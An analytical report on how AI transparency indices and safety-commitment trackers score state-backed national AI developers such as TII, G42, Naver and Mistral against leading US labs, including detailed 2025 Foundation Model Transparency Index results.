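# How transparency indices and commitment trackers compare national AI developers with leading US labs

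## What the scorecards measure and who counts as a national developer

The companies and public institutes that build foundation models, the large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, know far more about them than outsiders do, including what data went into them, how they did on tests for dangerous abilities, and often who is using them and for what. Since 2023 a handful of university groups and nonprofits have tried to narrow that gap by scoring developers. Some keep a transparency index, which counts how many defined items of information a developer makes public. Others keep a commitment tracker, which records whether a developer did what it publicly promised. Most of the developers scored are American companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but governments elsewhere have begun to back developers of their own. A national developer is one that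 a government owns, funds or has selected to build models for its country. A ministry considering one may want to know how it compares with the leading US labs.

Scores for national AI developers and leading US labs are hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. It gave 24% to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company with close ties to the Emirati state, and 20% to Google DeepMind. The two best-known indices, the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) and the AI Safety Index, can't be used to check this result because neither scores G42. Whether G42 is more careful than Google DeepMind or just has a better-written policy depends on what the scorers read and what they count.

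### The documents

Scorers work mostly from documents, of which four kinds matter. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a particular model and reports its capabilities, its limits and the safety tests the developer ran. A technical report deals more with how the model was built, including its architecture and size, its training data and the computing power used. The two overlap, and some developers combine them in one file. An outsider who has both can form a fair idea of what the developer built and what its tests found, but not of what the developer will do if its next model turns out to be dangerous.

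A safety framework is a company policy stating how the developer will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for releasing a model, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer commits to extra protections. One of G42's thresholds is a model that could help a person with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development altogether.

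A usage policy tells customers who may use the model and for what. A fuller policy also explains how the developer enforces these rules and how often it has had to. Usage policies reveal little about the model itself. They also have much less practical force when a developer has released open weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download, because the developer cannot watch or cut off people who run their own copies.

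These documents are not interchangeable, so a developer's score depends on which ones the scorer reads. Stelling and colleagues read only safety frameworks and excluded system cards, mainly because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a card may record something the developer did once. For example, in 2022 Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for failures nobody had listed beforehand. If the company's current framework does not mention the practice, a reader cannot know whether Anthropic still does it or dropped it after one experiment. The rule is defensible, but under it a developer with excellent system cards and a thin framework will score badly.

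### Five scorecards

The FMTI comes closest to a plain count of disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines 100 indicators, each an item of information with a rule for awarding a point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the developer's flagship model (data, labour, computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. A developer earns the point for disclosing the item, whatever it reveals, so one that published alarming test results could outscore one that published none.

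METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, lists companies' safety frameworks but does not grade them. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to the existing frameworks and names the signatories that have not produced one. METR adds that listing a document does not endorse its substance. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to grade the original sixteen signatories on whether they had kept the promise by the deadline of February 10, 2025.

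Unlike METR's list, SaferAI's ratings assess the content of the frameworks. The French nonprofit released its first ratings in October 2024 (Chow, 2024), based on every public document it could find, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues later considered only the frameworks and scored each one against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

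The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the five. Institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, ranging from benchmark results to whistleblowing policies, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades in six domains. The experts did their own grading, but the index draws on SaferAI's criteria and evidence for the domain on safety frameworks, so the two scorecards are not wholly independent.

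| Scorecard | Who runs it | What it measures | Latest edition | Unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley (Wan and colleagues) | How many of 100 defined items a developer discloses about its flagship model and its own practices | December 2025, the third | Points out of 100 |
| List of frontier AI safety policies | METR | Whether a company has published a safety framework | Running list; twelve frameworks in December 2025 | None; a company is on the list or not |
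| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | Whether signatories kept the promise they made at Seoul | Report of February 2025 | Letter grade; the best was B- |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | How fully a published framework covers 65 criteria of risk management | Updated July 2026 | Per cent |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practice, policy and disclosure across six domains | July 2026, the fourth | Letter grade, A+ to F, with a number from 4.3 to 0 |

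The Future of Life Institute is the source for the date of SaferAI's last update. The figures for G42 and Google DeepMind are older. They come from a scoring round in which Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the order of the companies may have changed.

Scores from different scorecards can't be converted into one another, even when they look alike. Anthropic's score was the highest of the twelve companies SaferAI rated, but it was only 34% because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard that no company in the industry comes near meeting. On the FMTI, 34 points would put a developer below the average of about 41.

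### Degrees of state involvement

"National developer" covers a wide range of arrangements, which the scorecards do not help to distinguish. Three of the FMTI's 100 indicators concern dealings with governments: the developer's largest government contracts, its coordination with public bodies after release, and the commitments it has made to governments. Neither the FMTI nor the other four scorecards have a criterion for who owns or funds the developer. The table below therefore relies on what is generally known about each organisation, which is more certain for the public bodies than for the companies.

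| Degree of involvement | Example | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Government research body | Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Abu Dhabi, maker of the Falcon models | Runs and funds it through the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council |
| Public research consortium | Apertus, by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Funds the institutions and the supercomputer; researchers direct the work |
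| State-linked company | G42, Abu Dhabi | A sovereign fund, Mubadala, holds shares, and the country's national security adviser chairs the company |
| Private firm chosen for a state programme | Naver, South Korea | The science ministry picked its cloud subsidiary in 2025 as one of five teams to build a national model |
| Private firm with public support | Mistral, France | The public investment bank Bpifrance holds a minority stake |

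Ownership and control do not always go together. Public money funds Apertus almost as fully as it funds TII, yet no Swiss ministry decides what the model should be for. G42 is the hardest to classify. Microsoft is also an investor, and without a full shareholder register, the evidence supports calling G42 "state-linked" but not "state-owned".

Under the strictest reading, Naver counted as a chosen developer for only a few months, because the Korean ministry dropped its team from the programme in January 2026, after the first round of evaluation. Naver had published its safety framework in 2024, before the ministry chose any developers, so the framework's score cannot be attributed to state selection.

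Selling models to a government should not be enough to make a company a national developer under this definition. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use and now seek defence partnerships. If such sales were enough, the leading US labs would also count as national developers, leaving no separate group to compare them with.

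The FMTI team scores the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the Future of Life Institute scores both along with Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). These are the most prominent non-Western companies on the two big indices, but they don't represent state-backed developers in general, because being regulated by a state is different from being owned by one. The Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings on safety frameworks and governance largely to the Chinese regulatory environment, since none of the three has published a framework.

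American authorities also regulate AI companies, sometimes drastically. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its newly released Fable 5 model under an export-control directive, but nobody concluded that Anthropic was an arm of the American state. Treating a Chinese company as state-backed should require the same kind of evidence as for any other company: a state shareholding, a grant, or selection for a national programme. There is some evidence for Z.ai, because investment funds owned by Chinese cities have put money into it. That would place Z.ai near Mistral rather than TII, and it would not be evidence that DeepSeek is state-backed.

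### Practice, documentation and publication

When a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the test is practice, the written record of the method and result, which may stay internal, is documentation, and making that record public is publication. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, lists these duties separately. In the wording METR quotes, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. An outside scorer usually sees only what the developer has published, so a low score may mean that the developer never ran the test or that it ran the test and didn't publish the result.

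The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult for its own index to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. The FMTI has less of this problem because it is meant to measure only disclosure, but changes in its scores are still easy to misread. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model. Wan and colleagues found that it no longer did so in 2025. The company presumably still has these figures for its newer model but has become less willing to publish them, so the lost points are not evidence that it stopped measuring.

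A developer can also publish commitments that it does not carry out. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues note. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), an evidence sheet for the expert panel, listed xAI's framework as published and "substantially implemented". That description came from xAI's own survey answers. The institute was right to separate signing, publishing and implementing, but a company's own account of its conduct is weak evidence of implementation.

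SaferAI rates the documentation that developers publish and takes it at face value. Stelling and colleagues concede that the ratings may be too low for a developer with strong practices but little documentation, and too high for one that makes detailed promises but doesn't keep them. Only an independent audit could distinguish these cases. G42's lead over Google DeepMind therefore means that its written policy commits it to somewhat more, not that it handles its models better. Google DeepMind's policy relies on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which the scorers mark down. SaferAI also helped G42 write its policy, as the paper discloses.

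The distinction matters more for national developers than for private labs, because a state body could report to its ministry in great detail and publish nothing. Both the FMTI and METR's list would then record only the lack of publication. A similar problem already affects the scoring of Chinese companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), binding Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents give firms there a stronger baseline of accountability on some indicators than Western firms have. The institute therefore gives its graders a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they do not judge these firms by American and European habits of voluntary public documentation. It has not written one for the Emirates or South Korea, since it scores no developer from either country.

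## Choosing which developers to score, and who is left out

Each of the five scorecards selects developers differently. The Future of Life Institute scores no developers from the United Arab Emirates or South Korea because of how it picks companies, not because of anything it learned about developers there. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have a score or a listed framework on all five scorecards, but no national developer does.

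### The FMTI's invitations

To choose developers for the 2025 FMTI, Wan and colleagues contacted 23, looking for prominent foundation models and a mix of company types, countries and kinds of model. Each developer had to be a company, because the practices of nonprofits and universities "naturally differ" from those of for-profit firms. It also had to have released a foundation model in 2025, so that the index would cover active developers.

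The team asked each company for a report on its own practices. Seven agreed, all of which had taken part the year before. According to the project's own site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share that agreed fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%. Z.ai and Stability AI never replied, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it does not see itself as an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency does not suit a company that sells to businesses. The third objection is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

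The team used public material to score six companies that did not take part, because it thought them too significant to leave out. It chose Anthropic and xAI for their position at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image models. Microsoft, which had a score in 2024, also declined to take part and now has none. A national developer that ignores the invitation may therefore still be scored if the team considers it important enough.

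The rule that a developer must be a company excludes both TII and Apertus. The rule has little to do with state involvement. G42, a company, was eligible for an invitation, while TII, a research institute in the same city, was not.

The argument for the rule is that it makes developers easier to compare. This is somewhat persuasive for the indicators about a model's use, which cover the developer's largest business customers, the split between consumer and business use, and the number of monthly users of its main products. A university consortium that gives its model away may have almost nothing to report on these. But the indicators about what went into the model make as much sense for a public body as for a firm.

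The FMTI has also scored a publicly supported model. Its 2023 edition assessed Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, on BLOOMZ. That model derives from BLOOM, which an international research collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face scored well above average. The FMTI team could mark the commercial indicators as not applicable to a public institute and score it on the rest. A ministry choosing between Falcon and a Mistral model would learn more from a partial score than from no score.

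The requirement of a recent release is easier to defend, because few people need to know how a developer documented a model that it has since replaced, but it favours developers that release often. The FMTI team selected each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The Swiss institutions released Apertus that September, so it would have missed the edition even if universities had been eligible. South Korea's science ministry chose the teams for its national programme in August 2025, so the FMTI team could not have invited them as national developers.

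Limited staff is a better reason for scoring only a small number of companies. The 2025 edition took a year to complete. For each company that sent no report, two team members scored every indicator, and a Chinese-speaking author had to annotate material that was not in English. Adding Naver would probably require someone who reads Korean.

Still, limited staff explains only how many companies the team scores, not which ones. The team gave one of the six extra places to Midjourney and none to Naver, which was a decision about which gap in coverage mattered more. The staffing limit may also be easing. The team tried using an AI agent to search for information and found it useful, though a person still had to check everything it retrieved. That agent ran on Claude 4, a 2025 model, and agents have improved considerably since.

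### Leaderboard rank and region

The Future of Life Institute first selects companies by capability, using Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers to the same question. For the July 2026 index, it used the April 11 ranking, along with older rankings that show how long a company has stayed near the top. It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems, and it requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

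These criteria leave room for discretion. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research aimed at superintelligence. Mistral, the only European company, had no grade in the previous edition. The institute probably included it to meet the regional requirement, but does not say which criterion each company met.

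The regional requirement does not help developers in the Emirates or South Korea, because both countries are in Asia, which three Chinese companies already represent. It would not help Apertus either, since Mistral represents Europe. Africa, South America and Australia have no reserved place. The institute plans to cover more regions and companies as the frontier changes.

The main argument for choosing developers this way is severe risk. The institute's report opens with Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A model well behind the frontier is much less likely to be able to do that. The seven reviewers have limited time, and if the aim is to identify who might cause a catastrophe, that time is better spent on OpenAI than on TII.

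But the index also grades companies on current harms, including user privacy, watermarking and military use. A model can expose a citizen's records or give bad advice about benefits whatever its leaderboard rank, and governments often back national models for use in public services. For these harms, how many people depend on a model and what they use it for may matter more than its rank.

Arena is also an imperfect guide to severe risk, because its voters choose the answer they prefer and don't test what a model could do for someone trying to misuse it. A model built mainly for Korean speakers also has little chance of ranking high overall, whatever its strengths in Korean. South Korea's science ministry judges its national teams differently. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026), expert reviewers and users together account for 60 of the 100 points, and benchmarks account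 for the rest. One of the benchmarks tests performance, safety and reliability in the context of Korean language and culture. Detailed safety results from that test would be more useful to outside scorers than an Arena ranking.

### Signatories and published frameworks

The other three scorecards all start from the Seoul commitments, the promises made at the Seoul summit. The Midas Project covers only the original signatories, while METR also follows those that joined later. Starting from these commitments makes the comparison fair, since every company listed made the same promise. It also brings in more national developers than either index does. TII, G42, Naver, Mistral and Z.ai were all among the original sixteen signatories.

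The drawback is that neither tracker covers developers that never signed, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Z.ai did sign, and METR lists it among the companies that had not yet published a framework in December 2025. Someone who looked only at the trackers might think worse of Z.ai than of DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had not published a framework either.

A developer can also publish a framework without having signed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, did so in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The laboratory is not among the twelve on METR's list. There may be a good reason for this, since the framework reads more as guidance for developers in general than as a promise about the laboratory's own models. Even so, a ministry that relied on the list would not learn that the framework exists.

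SaferAI scored an even narrower group of developers. Stelling and colleagues rated only the signatories that had published a framework, because the others had no text to rate. This also kept the work manageable, since the twelve frameworks came to a little over 100 pages. Four researchers could read them closely enough to make 780 judgements, one for each company on each criterion. Small developers such as Naver therefore got a detailed assessment that neither of the big indices offers.

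Scoring only developers that have published a framework can make publishing a weak one look worse than publishing none. Naver scored 10% and ranks eleventh of twelve. TII promised a framework but had not produced one, so it appears only in a footnote with five other signatories. If Stelling and colleagues had given those six a zero, the median would have dropped from 18% to 13.5%, and Naver would have ranked eleventh of eighteen.

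A zero would be defensible in a rating of written commitments, because these six companies had published no framework. The Future of Life Institute's panel treats the same gap more severely, giving Mistral, which has no framework, an F for that domain.

IBM and Samsung both signed the Seoul commitments but don't fit either group. METR notes that IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung has published one for AI that runs on its devices. Stelling and colleagues did not rate either company or mention either in their footnote on missing frameworks.

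### Coverage of national developers

The table below shows how these rules affect particular developers. It includes Alibaba and DeepSeek because readers often use their scores to judge state-backed developers, although there is little evidence that either company is state-backed. It also includes Cohere, a Canadian company that its government helps to fund, and the three teams still in South Korea's programme after the second evaluation in August 2026: LG, SK Telecom and Upstage.

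According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, Naver's team lost its place because it used components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. The rules were unclear on this when the teams submitted their models. The table still includes Naver because these scorecards have rated few other developers that a state has ever selected.

| Developer | FMTI (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | SaferAI ratings (round of twelve) | METR's list (December 2025) | Seoul Commitment Tracker (February 2025) |
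|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Listed as missing | Listed as missing | Scored |
| G42 | Not considered | Excluded by rule | Scored | Framework listed | Scored |
| Naver | Not considered | Excluded by rule | Scored | Framework listed | Scored |
| Mistral | Scored without taking part | Scored | Listed as missing | Listed as missing | Scored |
| Z.ai | No reply, not scored | Scored | Listed as missing | Listed as missing | Scored |
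| DeepSeek | Scored without taking part | Scored | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule |
| Alibaba | Scored without taking part | Scored | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule |
| Apertus | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule |
| Cohere | Declined, not scored | Excluded by rule | Scored | Framework listed | Scored |
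| LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | Not considered | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule |

Some of these entries are inferences. The Future of Life Institute names the companies it chose but not the ones it passed over, so "excluded by rule" in its column means that the developer does not appear to meet the published criteria. "Not considered" means there is no sign that the developer was invited. This label appears only under the FMTI, whose team decides which developers to contact, and it is slightly uncertain because Wan and colleagues count ten developers that they contacted and did not score, but name only nine.

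No developer in the table is scored by both SaferAI and either of the two indices. SaferAI rated G42, Naver and Cohere, which neither index scores. The indices cover Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and, in one case, Z.ai, none of which SaferAI rated. The six companies with both a SaferAI rating and an FMTI score are all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A reader who doubts SaferAI's rating of OpenAI can see how the company did on two other scorecards, but for G42 the only other grade comes from the Midas Project, which, like SaferAI, assessed the company's safety framework.

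The table also shows that the two indices provide little information about state-backed developers as a group. Of the developers in the table with some evidence of state backing, only Mistral has a score on both indices. Mistral is a private firm, so its poor scores do not indicate how a government institute or a Korean national team would do.

Different kinds of omission should not count equally against a developer. "Listed as missing" is evidence about the developer's conduct, because TII, Mistral and Z.ai made a public promise and had not kept it by the date of the list. The evidence is limited, since any of them may have an internal policy, but a ministry considering buying from one of them has good reason to ask for the document.

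Failing to take part in the FMTI reveals much less. Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, yet all three have published safety frameworks. Z.ai never answered the FMTI team, but in 2026 it completed the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not complete. A company may ignore one questionnaire and answer another for ordinary reasons, such as which employee opened the email.

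Neither "excluded by rule" nor "not considered" is evidence about a developer's openness or safety. All five scorecards exclude Apertus, even though its makers have published the model's weights, training code and a detailed account of its data. Likewise, the absence of bad marks for LG or Upstage means only that none of the five bodies has assessed them.

Several entries could soon change. Wan and colleagues describe the FMTI as annual, and the Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. DeepSeek's extension covered only the July edition, so its inclusion in the next may depend on the Arena ranking of its V4 model, which it released after the institute had made its selection.

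## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index defines disclosure, and its results

Mistral, the only developer on the 2025 FMTI with some evidence of state backing, scored 18 out of 100. The two Chinese companies scored higher, DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, and the four leading US labs scored between 31 and 46. The team published this edition, the index's third, on December 9, 2025, the date of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). No newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

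### How a developer earns a point

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point, so disclosing the name of a web crawler counts as much as disclosing the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an invented example of a good answer. Of the 34 indicators on resources, 20 concern training data, nine concern computing power, and the other five cover training methods, the organisation of the team and the total cost. The 30 on the model cover its design, who can access it, its abilities and risks, what the developer did to reduce those risks, and how it released the model. The 36 on use cover customers, monitoring after release, rules for users and the developer's own accountability.

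The data size indicator, one of the more exact, requires a developer to report how much data it trained on, separately for text, images and sound, to at least one significant figure. Data collected but not used doesn't count. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, two papers together earned DeepSeek the point. One gives 14.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for the underlying model, and the other allows an estimate of about 4 billion for the later training that produced R1, the model the team scored. Mistral's help pages say that the company does not communicate about its training datasets, so it did not earn the point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not earn it either.

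To earn the point on risk evaluation, a developer must test its model before release for most of the risks it has listed, and publish numerical results when the model comes out. Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did so. Because each developer writes its own list of risks, a company that considers only milder ones can earn the point more easily. IBM's published results cover seven kinds of harm, including explicit content, violence and substance abuse, but none is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks.

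To score on the indicator for government use, a developer must disclose the five largest government contracts for its model, ranked by value. It may leave out a contract if a confidentiality agreement covers the contract's existence. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* notes that Mistral advertises that defence departments in several countries trust it, and that it names France Travail, the French public employment service, as a partner. Mistral didn't say which contracts were its largest, so it got no point. This indicator could reveal a good deal about a national developer, but the confidentiality exception could hide the defence contracts that outsiders would most want to know about.

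The indicator on government commitments requires an exhaustive list of what the developer has promised to governments wherever it offers the model. Mistral earned this point for the Seoul commitments and for signing the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. As evidence, the scorers cited two links to British and EU government pages rather than a list from Mistral. Mistral therefore earned a point for promising a safety framework that it had not published, and a reader who saw only the point could easily assume that it had kept the promise.

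A developer can also earn some points by stating that it does not do something. A customer who knows that a company has no bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) is better informed than one who has to guess. But Mistral got three of its 18 points because its terms of service forbid customers to test its products for vulnerabilities. Stanford CRFM took this ban as disclosure that Mistral has no bug bounty, no procedure for outsiders to report flaws, and no legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. The first two inferences are doubtful, since a company can forbid unapproved testing and still accept reports. Without these points, Mistral would have 15, one more than the companies in last place.

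The scorers also varied in whether they would calculate figures that a developer had not stated. DeepSeek published the number of hours its chips ran. For the indicator on training time, the scorers used this and other published figures to calculate a total of 67 days, and awarded the point. For the indicator on computing power, they noted that the same chip hours would allow an estimate but awarded nothing, because DeepSeek had not stated the total. Either approach is reasonable, but using both makes DeepSeek's score depend partly on which calculations the scorers chose to do.

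### When another party holds the information

A company that rents its computers may not know how much electricity a training run used. A new rule in the 2025 edition therefore lets a developer earn the point by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the party that does. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the developer is clear about the restriction.

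To score on the energy indicator, a developer would normally report its energy use, usually in megawatt-hours, and explain how it measured or estimated the figure. If its computing provider won't supply the data, the developer can instead state what information it lacks and why. Mentioning the provider isn't enough. AI21 Labs wrote that its providers run sustainability and carbon-offset programmes, but got no points for energy, carbon or water.

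The rule is fair to small companies, and a regulator can see from it whom to ask. But a company can now earn a point without making the information public. Writer earned all five points on usage data, and IBM earned four. Yet Wan and colleagues report that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, and that IBM and Writer both said they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models. Writer presumably earned at least one of its five points by explaining what it does not know.

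A national developer, such as a public institute that trained its model on a state supercomputer, could earn the point under this rule by naming the computing centre as the holder of the energy data, even if the same ministry funds both. The energy indicator refers only to "another party", but the indicator on outside access to training data requires a third party that is financially independent of the developer. A similar condition for energy data would stop a public developer from earning the point by naming another arm of the same government.

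### The 2025 scores

The table gives the full results. Its customer column uses the FMTI team's test. A company counts as serving both consumers and businesses if it has a consumer app on Google's app store and also sells direct access to its model through a programming interface. A company with only the interface counts as business-focused, and one with only the app counts as consumer-focused.

| Company | Headquarters | Model scored | Weights | Customers | Score |
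|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | Granite 3.3 | Open | Businesses | 95 |
| Writer | US | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Businesses | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Businesses | 66 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 4 | Closed | Both | 46 |
| Google | US | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Both | 41 |
| Amazon | US | Nova Premier | Closed | Businesses | 39 |
| OpenAI | US | o3 | Closed | Both | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | R1 | Open | Both | 32 |
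| Meta | US | Llama 4 | Open | Consumers | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | Open | Both | 26 |
| Mistral | France | Medium 3 | Closed | Both | 18 |
| Midjourney | US | V7 | Closed | Consumers | 14 |
| xAI | US | Grok 3 | Closed | Both | 14 |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28. These scores differ from the totals in the table, and only the table's totals produce the reported average of 40.69.

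Each score covers one model, and Mistral's score of 18 is for its flagship, Medium 3, which was closed. The company had released the weights and architecture of the smaller Mistral Small 3, but the scorers decided they couldn't infer the flagship's design from them. A government planning to run Mistral Small on its own servers would know more about that model than the score reflects.

### Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba beside the US labs

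The next table breaks down seven companies' scores by domain and shows some of the topics within each. The points are converted from the percentages that Wan and colleagues report for each topic. For Google, these percentages and the published medians only narrow the points to a small range.

| Domain or topic (points available) | Mistral | DeepSeek | Alibaba | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
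|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All resources (34) | 0 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8–10 | 7 |
| How it acquired data (12) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Computing power (9) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All on the model (30) | 6 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Basic information on the model (4) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Risks (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Measures against risks (5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
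| All on use (36) | 12 | 7 | 8 | 21 | 26 | 18–20 | 12 |
| Usage data (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Mistral scored 0 out of 34 on resources, OpenAI scored 1 and Anthropic scored 3. Outside the top three companies, the average was only about 4, so secrecy about training data and computing power is an industry-wide problem. The two Chinese companies are somewhat more open about these matters than OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine of the thirteen companies disclosed their computing provider, but Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The notes to that indicator list a national supercomputer as one possible answer, so disclosing the provider could reveal state support that the indicator on government contracts would miss.

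Wan and colleagues suggest that companies avoid discussing their data because of copyright lawsuits, and that they see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Google argues that exact figures would expose trade secrets and could help attackers. These reasons only partly explain why companies withhold this information, since IBM earned all 34 points. Law may soon have more influence on disclosure, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The FMTI team aligned its data indicators with the official template for that summary, so if Mistral complies, its next flagship model will probably score above the company's current zero.

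DeepSeek's 11 points come mainly from its papers on R1 and the underlying V3 model. Stanford CRFM found no list of its main data sources, no breakdown of the data by language, and no code for training the model. DeepSeek reported computing costs of about $5.6 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1, but got no point for cost because it left out all other costs, such as staff and data.

Mistral does fall well behind on disclosure about the model itself. Stanford CRFM's evidence on Medium 3 is mostly a launch post, terms of service and help pages, with no technical report or system card. The launch post gives plenty of benchmark results, but Mistral does not disclose the model's size or architecture, a list of the risks it considered, or any safety test results. It earned a point for its roadmap because the launch post hinted that something "large" would follow within weeks.

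Mistral published no technical report, but neither did Meta for Llama 4, and OpenAI and Google also got no points for basic information about their models. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Mistral published no safety tests, but Google and Meta didn't earn the point for risk evaluation either. DeepSeek at least lists the risks it considered, including false answers, privacy, copyright and discrimination. Alibaba got no points for risks or for measures against them.

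Disclosure of risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a company would delay a release or add safeguards, comes closest to separating American developers from others. Seven of the thirteen companies disclosed them. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, which is unsurprising because none of them had published a safety framework. But Midjourney and xAI, both American, also disclosed none, and three companies from two countries are too few to support a general claim about developers outside the United States.

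The largest differences concern what happens after release. DeepSeek and Alibaba earned none of the 19 points for usage data, the model's impact and monitoring. Neither company disclosed a clear procedure for reporting flaws, figures on who uses its models, or a policy on disclosing security incidents. Mistral scored higher, but its three monitoring points were for banning vulnerability tests. The scorers found no policy on how Mistral's model should behave, figures on how often the company enforces its rules for users, whistleblower policy, or information about who reviews a model before release.

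The US labs also leave large gaps in this domain. Google and Meta scored zero on usage data, and Meta's total on use was 12, the same as Mistral's. Anthropic scored highest of the seven partly because it published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. A ministry could realistically press Mistral for safety test results and a monitoring policy, since some competitors already publish them. It could just as legitimately ask for Mistral's main sources of training data, but Mistral could fairly answer that OpenAI doesn't publish its own either.

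### Region, open weights and customers

The nine US companies averaged 43.0, and the four others (AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) averaged 35.5. Those four have little in common apart from not being American. Each average depends heavily on one company, because without the highest scorer in each group the averages fall to 36.5 and 25.3.

Almost all of the regional gap comes from the indicators on use. On basic information about the model, the four non-US companies averaged 56% and the nine US companies 31%, although Wan and colleagues write that US companies do better on average in every subdomain. The team also acknowledges a possible bias, since all its members work in the United States and some indicators may reflect Western practices. For example, a Chinese company may deal with its government through channels that the indicator on post-release coordination does not cover. To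 reduce this problem, a team member searched again in Chinese, which helps with finding documents but not with deciding what should count.

Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators. Midjourney and xAI, two US companies, also matched on 88. Two companies that both disclose little will agree on most indicators whatever their nationality, so the match between Alibaba and DeepSeek does not show a Chinese style of disclosure.

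The five developers with open weights averaged 50.0, against 34.9 for the eight with closed weights. This gap too depends on a few companies. Without IBM and AI21 Labs in the open group and Writer in the closed group, the averages are 29.7 and 29.6. Releasing the weights earns one point directly and makes a few others easier to earn, such as those for a model's size and architecture. It does not require a company to disclose where its data came from or how it tested for risks, so a government that favours open models because it expects better documentation may not get it.

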